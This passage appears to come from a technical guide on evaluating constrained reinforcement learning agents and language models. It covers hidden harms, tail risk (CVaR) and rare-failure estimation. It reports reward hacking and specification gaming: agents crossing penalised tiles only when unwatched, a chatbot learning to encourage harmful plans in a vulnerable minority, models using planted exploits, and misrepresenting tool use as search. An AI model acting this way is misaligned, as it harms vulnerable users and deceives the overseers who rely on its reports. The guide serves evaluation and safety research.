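| Outcome | Reward | Recorded cost | Independent check |
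|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves a parcel at the wrong door | Full | 0 | Call the customer |
| A pedestrian steps into the road to let it pass | Full | 0 | Watch video from a second camera |
| It hits something while its contact sensor restarts | Full | 0 | Inspect the robot for damage |
| It blocks a wheelchair ramp while waiting | Full | 0 | Watch video from a second camera |

Every row with real harm and zero cost is a candidate for a new term in the cost function. The list will still be incomplete, so the designer also needs to audit episodes in full:

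1. Choose the episodes with a random number generator after they have finished, so that nothing during an episode can reveal whether it will be in the sample.
2. Keep episodes with missing data in the pool. Replacing them with complete ones would repeat the regulators' mistake.
3. Have people judge each episode from an independent record, without seeing its cost first. Ask them to describe anything harmful, not only the outcomes on the list.
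4. Assign a cost to each uncounted harm and add the average to the recorded cost.
5. Run the agent in matched pairs of episodes that differ only in whether it can see that somebody is watching. If it does more harm when unwatched, the recorded cost from supervised tests is too low.

Suppose the robot's recorded cost averages 20 per episode and its budget is 25. The reviewers audit 200 randomly chosen episodes and find six with uncounted harm, which they value at 300 each. That adds 6 × 300/200 = 9 to the average, so the best estimate of the true cost is 29, which is over the budget.

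Audits that find no harm are also informative, but only to a limited degree. If uncounted harm occurred in 1% of episodes, a random audit of 299 episodes would still miss all of it 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean audits, and more if reviewers miss some of the harm in the episodes they check. If the harm might be aimed at a minority of users, the designer should sample those users' episodes separately.

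When an audit finds a new kind of harm, the designer adds it to the cost function, retrains the agent, and draws a new sample of its behavior. The old sample shows only what the previous agent did, and the retrained agent may have moved to a different outcome that the cost function doesn't count. For example, once covering dirt counts as a cost, a robot may start carrying the dirt around instead.

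## Measure the worst episodes as well as the average

Once the cost formula has passed its checks, the designer can test the saved agent and see how its cost varies between episodes. The most useful number to report beside the average is CVaR at 10%, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. With 100 test episodes, that is the average of the ten highest costs.

Suppose an agent with a budget of 25 has these results:

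| Number of episodes | Cost |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0 each |
| 20 | 15 each |
| 10 | 40, 55, 60, 80, 95, 110, 130, 160, 210, 310 |

The ten highest costs add up to 1,250, so CVaR at 10% is 125. The average over all 100 episodes is 15.5, so the agent meets its budget, but its worst ten episodes cost five times the budget on average. If the number of episodes isn't a multiple of ten, the calculation includes a fraction of one episode's cost. With 25 episodes, for example, the designer adds the two highest costs to half of the third-highest and divides by 2.5.

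The share of episodes over budget is also worth reporting, but it can't replace CVaR because it doesn't measure how far over they are. Here it is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the worst episode had cost 910 instead of 310, while CVaR would rise to 185. In a real example, Tetteh and Fleming trained one robot in an arena with one hazard and another in an arena with two. The second robot stayed within budget in more of its test episodes (94% versus 90%), but its worst tenth had a higher average cost (116.2 versus 40.9). Its six over-budget episodes must have averaged at least 177, because the other four in that tenth were within budget.

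Some training methods deliberately discard how far an episode exceeds its budget. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1, so with a budget of 25, an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 900. Its rationale is that the size of the excess is secondary once an agent has broken its budget. That may suit a system where any violation is unacceptable, but designers can't calculate CVaR from capped costs, so they should keep the original values.

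Training logs can't replace a test of the saved agent here either. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the policy keeps changing during training, and that correlated episodes provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the designer chose the saved agent because it had the lowest CVaR of several candidates, it needs to be tested on new episodes, since its low CVaR may partly be due to luck.

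### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming applied this measure to five standard algorithms for constrained training. They tested all five on PointGoal1, where the Point robot has to reach a series of goals. They also tested two on PointGoal2, a harder version, and two on PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons. The budget was 25. They did one to four training runs in each case and ran 100 test episodes for each run.

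| Algorithm | Task | Return | Average cost | CVaR at 10% | CVaR as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
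| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine rows also exceeded the budget on average, so checking the average alone would have been enough to reject them. Only the CPO row met the budget on average while far exceeding it in the worst episodes. About 73% of CPO's total cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, and the other episodes had an average cost of less than 6.

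In another comparison, Tetteh and Fleming tested SAC-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and their own method, OQ-SAC, on four navigation tasks. Only two of the twelve combinations met the average limit, both on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box to a target:

| Method on PointPush1 | Average cost | CVaR at 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 | 9.5 |
| OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 | 10.2 |

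The earlier bound on CVaR means this ratio can't exceed 10 when costs are never negative, and it reaches 10 only if the worst tenth of episodes contains all the cost. A ratio of 9.5 therefore means that about 95% of the cost fell in the worst tenth. The published 10.2 is impossible and probably reflects rounding. If OQ-SAC's average was 20.4, it would round to 20, and the true ratio would be 10, with practically all the cost in the worst tenth of episodes.

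These three cases are good evidence that an average can hide high-cost episodes, but weak evidence about useful agents, because the navigation agents that met the average limit did almost none of the task. CPO's return was 2.9, while three other algorithms got more than 25 on the same task, and both PointPush1 returns were about zero.

The measurements are also noisy, since each run's CVaR is based on ten episodes. In the worked example above, replacing the 310-cost episode with a zero-cost one would lower CVaR from 125 to 95.5. CVaR also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 139 across three OQ-SAC runs on PointPush1.

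Averaging over training runs can hide an unsafe agent, just as averaging over episodes can hide an unsafe episode. On a task where the four-legged Ant robot must respect a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR averaged 15 over three runs, but at least one run exceeded 25. Anyone deploying a single saved agent therefore needs that agent's own figures. On the same task, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 2.9 and a CVaR of only 6.1, so a low average doesn't always hide high-cost episodes.

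The designer should also watch recordings of the ten worst episodes, because a single violent crash needs a different fix from violations that build up over time. When Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time for OQ-SAC, they found that violations accumulated over large parts of the run in the worst navigation episodes.

### What 100 episodes can miss

If an event occurs once in 1,000 episodes on average, the chance that 100 test episodes include none is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A test that finds no such events can only put an upper limit on their rate. At 95% confidence, the limit after n episodes is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n.

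| Clean episodes | Highest plausible rate | Average cost at that rate, if each event costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3 |

The first row implies that when the budget is 25 and an episode can cost as much as 1,000, it takes 119 episodes with no cost at all, not just 100, to show that the agent meets its budget even on average.

CVaR at 10% also dilutes very rare events. An event with a cost of 1,000 that happens once in 1,000 episodes adds 1 to the average, 10 to CVaR at 10%, and 100 to CVaR at 1%. A designer worried about such events should also report CVaR at 1%. With 100 episodes, that is the cost of the single worst episode. Averaging over the ten worst takes 1,000 episodes.

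Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes far more tests than ruling out a common one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, put the number of tests at roughly p/ε², where p is the failure rate and ε is the standard error the tester will accept. For a failure rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error of one in a million, that comes to ten million tests. At any low failure rate, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 observed failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the figures for a Go2 robot's control policy, which fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. It takes about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

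Tests that switch off an agent's randomness can miss even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Most of those responses may be very rare, but the test with one answer per request couldn't show whether a harmful response was rare or impossible.

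### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Testers often look for rare failures by choosing difficult cases, but the number of faults they find doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

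A tester can still estimate a rate from difficult cases by correcting for how often they occur in use, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a delivery robot meets an icy ramp in one episode in 1,000 and falls on one icy ramp in five, so it falls in one episode in 5,000. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary episodes will probably see no falls. If half of the 1,000 episodes have an icy ramp instead, the tester will see about 100 falls. Icy ramps are 500 times as common in this test as in use, so each fall counts as 1/500. The total is 0.2 falls per 1,000 episodes, or one in 5,000. The same weights work for costs.

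Angell and colleagues do this with a language model's responses. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

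Kim and colleagues instead have a program learn which inputs cause failures and test those more often. On variations of school math problems, this took up to 156 times fewer model runs. Their estimates also separated models that looked equally good, such as two that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same problem but had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

Importance sampling fails if the altered tests leave out a situation where the agent does harm, because reweighting can't account for cases that never appear. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that it also requires the tester to produce many failures, which may be unacceptable with a real machine.

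Developers who fine-tune a language model often want to know whether training made a failure rarer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Samples of 2,000 responses typically contained no failures either before or after this training, so developers couldn't tell from these samples whether it had worked. Their method reverses the change that training made to the model's word probabilities and continues past the original model until failures are common. It measures the failure rate there and how fast that rate is changing, then extrapolates back. With about 1,000 labeled responses, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements, and some of the rates were as low as one in 100,000. The method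 requires the word probabilities of both versions and assumes that the trend stays roughly straight.

Two other methods avoid altering the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort toward partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, only need to send prompts and read responses. They estimate a rare event's probability in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a response above some level of severity, and one in ten of those produces a response above a higher level, the higher level has a probability of one in 100. They used this method to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as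 200 evaluations. But the probabilities apply to prompts generated from a separate model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

A tester can also extrapolate from the riskiest test cases to rarer, worse ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then uses the ten riskiest to predict the worst in a much larger set. When 900 queries were used to predict the risk in 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but too rough to show that an agent meets a strict limit.

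Schwarzer and Niekum show that such forecasts are typically too high, which is the safer error, but can be too low if the test set misses a rare group of high-risk cases. If the group makes up one query in 1,000, a test of 900 queries has a 41% chance of missing it entirely, while 90,000 queries would include about 90 such cases. They built this problem into two experiments, one with adversarial prompts to a language model and one with hazard-filled layouts in a gridworld.

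### Replaying real use

A developer can replay past conversations instead of inventing test cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last response, and had a new model write a new one. They used the results to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the predictions with what happened after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall, but the simulation was usually better when a rate changed substantially.

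Even at this scale, the method can miss rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing an event that occurs once in ten million, the same as the chance of missing the one-in-1,000 event in 100 episodes.

The developers of GPT-5.4 attribute their largest prediction error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", where a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. More samples wouldn't have corrected that error. A robot's designer has the same problem if the simulator's floor is less slippery than the real one, so some tests have to take place on the real floor.

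### Split the results by group

Even an accurate CVaR doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose a chatbot does harm with a cost of 100 in every conversation with 2% of its users and does no harm to the rest. Its average cost is 2 and its CVaR at 10% is 20. Both are within a budget of 25, although every conversation with that 2% has a cost of four times the budget.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of behavior by training a chatbot on simulated user feedback. In one setting, users discussed personal problems, such as the temptation to use drugs. Most gave positive feedback for sound advice, but a vulnerable minority gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained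 it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This also happened when the background information didn't describe them as gullible, so any consistent difference between the groups may be enough for the chatbot to tell them apart.

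The study had no cost budget for an agent to exploit. Another language model played the users, so we don't know how strongly real people's feedback would have the same effect. The researchers cite a concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues in which ordinary RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Their experiment supports the general mechanism with real people, but it didn't test whether a model singles out a vulnerable minority.

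Standard tests often missed the problem. The researchers ran the trained chatbots through benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when every user was vulnerable. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to stop the harm. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked in some settings, but in a booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking at all.

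The benchmarks lacked the cues that triggered the behavior, so a designer needs test cases that include them. A random sample may contain too few such cases. If 2% of users are vulnerable, 100 random conversations will include none of them 13% of the time, and it takes about 5,000 conversations to include 100 vulnerable users. Running a fixed number of tests for each group takes fewer conversations. The designer can then report each group's results separately and weight them by the group's share of real use to get the overall average.

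Useful groups include the people least able to protect themselves and any conditions that the agent can detect, such as language, location or weather. Failures can also cluster around features nobody would think to check. Kim and colleagues found that 82% of one model's failures on a math problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A designer should also sort the worst episodes by every recorded feature and look for clusters. But with 20 groupings unrelated to the harm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level, so any cluster needs a new test.

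Group results also let the designer recalculate the average for a new site. Zhao argues that reliability depends on both the system and how it is used, since two people running the same program may have very different chances of triggering a fault. Suppose a robot's cost averages 5 on open floors and 60 on crowded ones. If 10% of the test floors are crowded, its average is 10.5, within a budget of 25. In a building where half the floors are crowded, the same robot averages 32.5, which is over budget.

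### What to report

The designer should choose the groups and a pass mark for each number before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Here is a filled-in report for a delivery robot, with invented numbers and approximate 95% ranges in brackets:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent | Saved version, with the same randomness as in use |
| Test | 1,000 new episodes: 70% dry, 28% wet and 2% icy, as on the planned routes |
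| Budget | 25 per episode, without discounting |
| Average cost | 12 (9 to 15) |
| CVaR at 10% | 89 (65 to 114) |
| CVaR at 1% | 420 |
| Highest cost | 760 |
| Episodes over budget | 10.2% |
| Share of all cost in the worst tenth | 74% |
| Deliveries completed | 96% |
| Episodes in which the robot hit a person | None, so a rate of up to 0.3% is plausible |
| Episodes with missing data | None |
| Uncounted harm found in random audits | Adds about 2 to the average |

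The same episodes, split by surface, give:

| Surface | Episodes | Average cost | CVaR at 10% | Highest plausible rate of hitting a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 700 | 6 | 45 | 0.4% |
| Wet | 280 | 20 | 140 | 1.1% |
| Icy | 20 | 110 | 700 | 14% |

The robot meets its average budget overall and on dry and wet surfaces, but on ice its average is more than four times the budget. Only 20 episodes took place on ice, and the CVaR there comes from two of them, so the designer should run several hundred more icy episodes. Until then, the robot should stay inside in freezing weather.

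## Distinguish exploitation from failure to learn

When an agent meets its budget and still does harm, the designer has to find out why before changing anything. There are at least three possible explanations, and more than one can apply.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: the agent earns reward through harm that the cost misses or undercounts | Harmful episodes earn more than harmless ones in the same conditions, and the recorded cost stays low | Correct the cost function |
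| Failure to learn: the agent never learned to do the task safely | Harmful episodes earn nothing extra, and the agent often does little of the task | Improve the training or simplify the task |
| Permitted harm: the cost records the harm, but the limit allows it | The harm appears in the cost record, and even a perfect learner could do it | Change the limit |

### Two definitions

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by what the designer intended, so nobody can apply the term without knowing the intention. They place surprising solutions on a spectrum from the flipped Lego block to AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished experts and helped the Go program win. They concede there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. A designer can avoid some of the argument by writing down before training which outcomes would count as harm.

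Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies instead. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is a policy's average return under the proxy and J₂ is its average return under the true reward. Suppose someone values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one clean room above two, so it is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen.

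To extend the definition to a cost budget, a designer can consider only the policies whose average recorded cost is within the budget. Let H be the true harm, including any harm the recorded cost leaves out. The designer can then check whether one of these policies has both a higher average return and a higher average H than another.

The delivery robot that takes its harmful route in 5% of episodes and the gridworld agent that crosses the penalized tile only when unwatched both meet their cost budgets while causing harm. The robot's recorded cost rises with the harm but stays within the limit, while the gridworld agent's recorded cost stays at zero because the cost function doesn't count the harm.

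A cost budget rarely makes a proxy reward unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, within any set containing some policy and all small variations on it, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. The policies within a budget normally form such a set, because a policy that costs less than the budget still does so after slight changes to its action probabilities. So unless return ranks these policies exactly as the true reward does, the budget almost always allows some change of policy that raises return but lowers the true reward. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and doesn't show that training will make such a change.

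If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, as long as the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition on visit counts as a correction.

### Classifying the cases

The navigation agents that met the limit on average cost look like failures to learn, because they earned almost no reward, and their average returns should be higher if their high-cost episodes had earned much. But CPO's average return of 2.9 doesn't rule out exploitation. The average would be the same if a tenth of its episodes earned 25 and the rest earned 0.4, and the high-earning episodes could be the ones with high costs.

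Safety compensation, in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones, is harm that the constraint permits. *Safe RLHF* starts with a limit on every response, then replaces it with a limit on the average because safety is hard to guarantee for all possible responses. A model that gives some unsafe responses can be a correct solution to the new problem. A designer who wanted every response to be safe could still call this specification gaming. But the unsafe responses brought no visible gain in helpfulness, since both of the average-limit models that Peng and colleagues tested ended up less helpful than they started. More likely, the harm remained because the constraint didn't require training to reduce it further once the average was low enough.

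Crossing the tile only when unwatched is exploitation, because it earns more than the detour and the penalty is never recorded. Another agent can do the same thing for a different reason. GPT-5-mini, for example, may not have known about the penalty.

Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem if the hidden reward differs from the reward the agent receives, and a robustness problem if they match. The two rewards are the same in Island Navigation, so the small language models that headed for the water had failed to learn the task.

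A fourth explanation is that a skilled agent learned the wrong goal even though the specification was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents whose unintended goal produces good results in training but bad ones in new situations. In one toy environment, agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each. In tests, they skillfully collected far more keys than they could use. A constrained robot could similarly learn to avoid yellow objects because every hazard in training was yellow, then drive into gray hazards at a new site. The remedy would be more varied training, since the cost function was already correct.

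### Does the label matter?

One argument against distinguishing exploitation from failure to learn is that a pedestrian hit by a robot is equally hurt in either case. On this view, the designer should measure the harm and reject any agent that causes too much of it, whatever the reason. The labels are also imprecise. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey, separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary between them fuzzy.

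This view is right for deciding whether to release an agent, since an agent that does too much harm fails whatever the cause. But the designer must then decide what to change, and the wrong remedy can make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings and a model of the reward. A better model of its surroundings will probably help if the agent is incompetent, but if its reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

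The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to learn as exploitation. If an agent can barely do its task, adding more costs may only teach it to stand still.

### Compare the return of costly and safe episodes

If an agent increases its return by causing harm, its over-budget episodes should have higher returns than those within budget. Tetteh and Fleming trained their OQ-SAC method on PointGoal1 separately for each of several hazard counts, and reported the average return both overall and for episodes within budget. With 16 hazards, the overall average was 6.8, and the 63% of episodes within budget averaged 4.9. The over-budget episodes therefore averaged (6.8 − 0.63 × 4.9)/0.37, or about 10.

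| Hazards | Episodes within budget | Their average return | Average return of the other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 28.0 | about 27 |
| 4 | 62% | 27.4 | about 27 |
| 8 | 34% | 27.7 | about 26 |
| 16 | 63% | 4.9 | about 10 |

With up to eight hazards, going over budget did not visibly increase reward. The agent trained with two hazards, for example, earned about −0.4 whether or not it went over budget. With 16 hazards, over-budget episodes earned twice as much reward as safe ones. This could mean that the robot gained reward by cutting through hazards, or that it sometimes barely moved, and so earned little and hit nothing.

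Differences between layouts can also mislead the designer. If high-cost episodes happen mostly in difficult layouts, their average reward may be lower even though cutting through a hazard always increases reward. The designer should therefore run the agent and a more cautious one on the same layouts and compare each pair of episodes. Fixing the random seed of each test episode, as Tetteh and Fleming did, makes this easy.

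Repeating the same episode can also help distinguish exploitation from failure to learn. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which is not. Exploitation should usually appear as bias, while many failures to learn appear as variance and resemble industrial accidents. But a model that always mistakes water for the goal fails consistently, and the delivery robot benefits from its harmful route even though it takes that route at random.

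### Tighten the budget and see where the harm moves

If the limit permits the harm, tightening it should reduce the harm but also lower the agent's return. For example, when the delivery robot's budget falls from 25 to 12.5, it can take the harmful route in at most 2.5% of episodes, and its average return falls from 11 to 10.5.

If the agent has failed to learn, return may collapse while the worst episodes stay just as bad. Tetteh and Fleming found this on PointGoal1, where stronger constraints pushed return toward zero but CVaR stayed above about 130. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go. In that case, more training might not help either, so it would help to check whether a person can steer the robot through the task safely.

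If the agent is exploiting a gap in what the cost counts, its recorded cost should fall while the uncounted harm stays the same or grows. Suppose that tightening the budget from 25 to 10 lowers the recorded cost from 20 to 9 per episode, but uncounted harm, estimated from random audits, rises from 9 to 18. The total only falls from 29 to 27, because the rise in uncounted harm offsets most of the drop in recorded cost.

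The audits have to cover enough episodes to show this. If each uncounted event costs 300, those averages correspond to 6 and 12 events in 200 audited episodes, a difference that could easily be chance. If the rates held over 1,000 audited episodes at each budget, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### Count the uncounted event

The most direct test of exploitation is to add the suspected event to the cost function and retrain the agent. The event should become rare if causing it was worthwhile only because it wasn't counted, but it may continue if the agent was causing it through incompetence.

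Osei's cleaning robot passed a version of this test, since it stopped covering dirt once doing so had a cost. But Osei also added demonstrations and trained the robot for 800 episodes instead of 500, so the cost may not explain the whole change. A better-controlled test would change only the cost and repeat the training with several random seeds.

The robot failed to deliver two pieces. Osei attributes both failures to incomplete learning, because the robot tended to move back and forth near the edge of the grid. That could explain the piece it left on the floor. The piece it was still carrying at the end is harder to classify, because discounting had weakened the penalty enough to make picking up the piece worthwhile. Letting the episode run past 40 steps would help classify it, because a robot that was merely slow would deliver the piece in the extra time.

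With a language model, a quicker test is to state the intended goal. In a gridworld called Boat Race, an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. They call its earlier behavior a clear exploit, but an exploit should earn observed reward, and the model's observed reward was −20 before it was told the goal. It seems more likely that the model didn't understand the task.

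Models trained on Boat Race seem to have exploited the reward rather than failed to learn. They stepped back and forth over one arrow tile, which earned about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden reward. However, another model earned 24 in observed reward by completing laps, so the observed reward gave agents little incentive to choose one behavior over the other.

### Compare weaker agents with stronger ones

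As agents become more capable, failures to learn should become less common, but exploitation may get worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments, mainly by varying the size of the agent's neural network. In five cases, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose, and in four of these the drop was sudden.

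In one of these cases, a traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed while the passengers in the stopped car did not move.

Training time, like network size, is a measure of capability. In the video game Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks didn't lower the true reward but longer training did. A designer should therefore vary training time as well, and save several versions of the agent during training. Automatic comparison with a trusted weaker agent can't yet replace these checks, because each detector that Pan and colleagues report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

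A weak agent can also look safe because it can't do the task. Before training, Çağatan and Zhao's Qwen2.5 models scored about as badly in Absent Supervisor as an agent that never reaches the goal, and their observed and hidden rewards differed by at most 6 points. After training, the gap was about 15 points in the larger models. Hidden reward also rose, because the models had learned to reach the goal. Since exploitation doesn't always lower the true reward compared with an earlier version of the model, it is better to compare the model with the best safe policy.

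Even a high safety score can reflect a misunderstanding. In another gridworld, the designer wants the agent not to disable a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden reward, but it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. A model that understood the tile might behave differently.

### Specification gaming in reasoning models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) released a suite of eight settings. Every leading model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

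Two of the settings use matched comparisons to separate gaming from ordinary mistakes. In one, a customer service model has to share a link where customers can rate it. A forgetful model would omit the link equally often for friendly and hostile customers, so the researchers count only the extra omissions for hostile customers as gaming.

They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

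Instructions given at the time of use reduced the gaming but didn't end it. Telling models to skip impossible tasks sharply cut the rate of gaming for OpenAI and xAI models, but left it unchanged or slightly higher for the others. Telling models not to use the specific exploit lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, where nobody knows all the exploits in advance.

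In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and used a program to detect when models used them. Forbidding exploits reduced their use but didn't end it, and most models cheated more as the games got harder. Exploitation and failure to learn can therefore be connected, since a model may turn to an exploit when it can't win honestly.

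Roth and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast each won about half of the games in which they didn't cheat, but GPT-5.4 used an exploit in 8.5% of runs and Grok in 28.5%. The difference in cheating is therefore hard to attribute to ability.

Neither suite gives a model a cost budget, but one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks has explicit constraints. A model working in sales needs another $45,000 to reach its quota, and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000. The quota is the model's top priority under the prompt, but it is also instructed to avoid selling a product that is about to be discontinued and to avoid discounts above 10%, while one customer wants 21% off.

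A stricter prompt prohibited both "under any circumstances", along with unconfirmed sales and sales that belonged to a colleague. Gaming fell almost to zero under this prompt, so the models were able to follow the rules. With the milder wording, a model might reasonably have read the discount cap as less important than the quota, which would make some of the invalid sales closer to permitted harm than to exploitation. The stricter prompt also listed every kind of invalid sale in the test, so it was like a cost function with no gaps.

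## Choose a stricter limit and test what it achieves

If the cost function records the harm and the agent can do the task, but too much harm still occurs in a few episodes, the designer needs a stricter limit. This can be a lower budget for average cost or a budget for something other than the average. The table applies five limits to the same agent, which has a cost of 0 in 99 test episodes and 2,000 in one.

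| Limit | Requirement | What it leaves free | Result for this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | The average is at most 25 | How the cost is spread over episodes | Passes, at 20 |
| Chance constraint | At most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 | How much those episodes cost | Passes, at 1% |
| CVaR at 10% | The worst tenth of episodes average at most 25 | How the cost is spread within that tenth | Fails, at 200 |
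| Per-episode cap | No episode costs more than 25 | A cost of up to 25 in every episode | Fails |
| Per-step rule | No step has any cost | Only harm that the cost function misses | Fails |

An agent whose worst episode had a cost of eighty times the budget satisfies both the average limit and the chance constraint, so using the two together wouldn't help. If that episode's cost had been 200,000, the agent would have violated the average limit but still satisfied the chance constraint.

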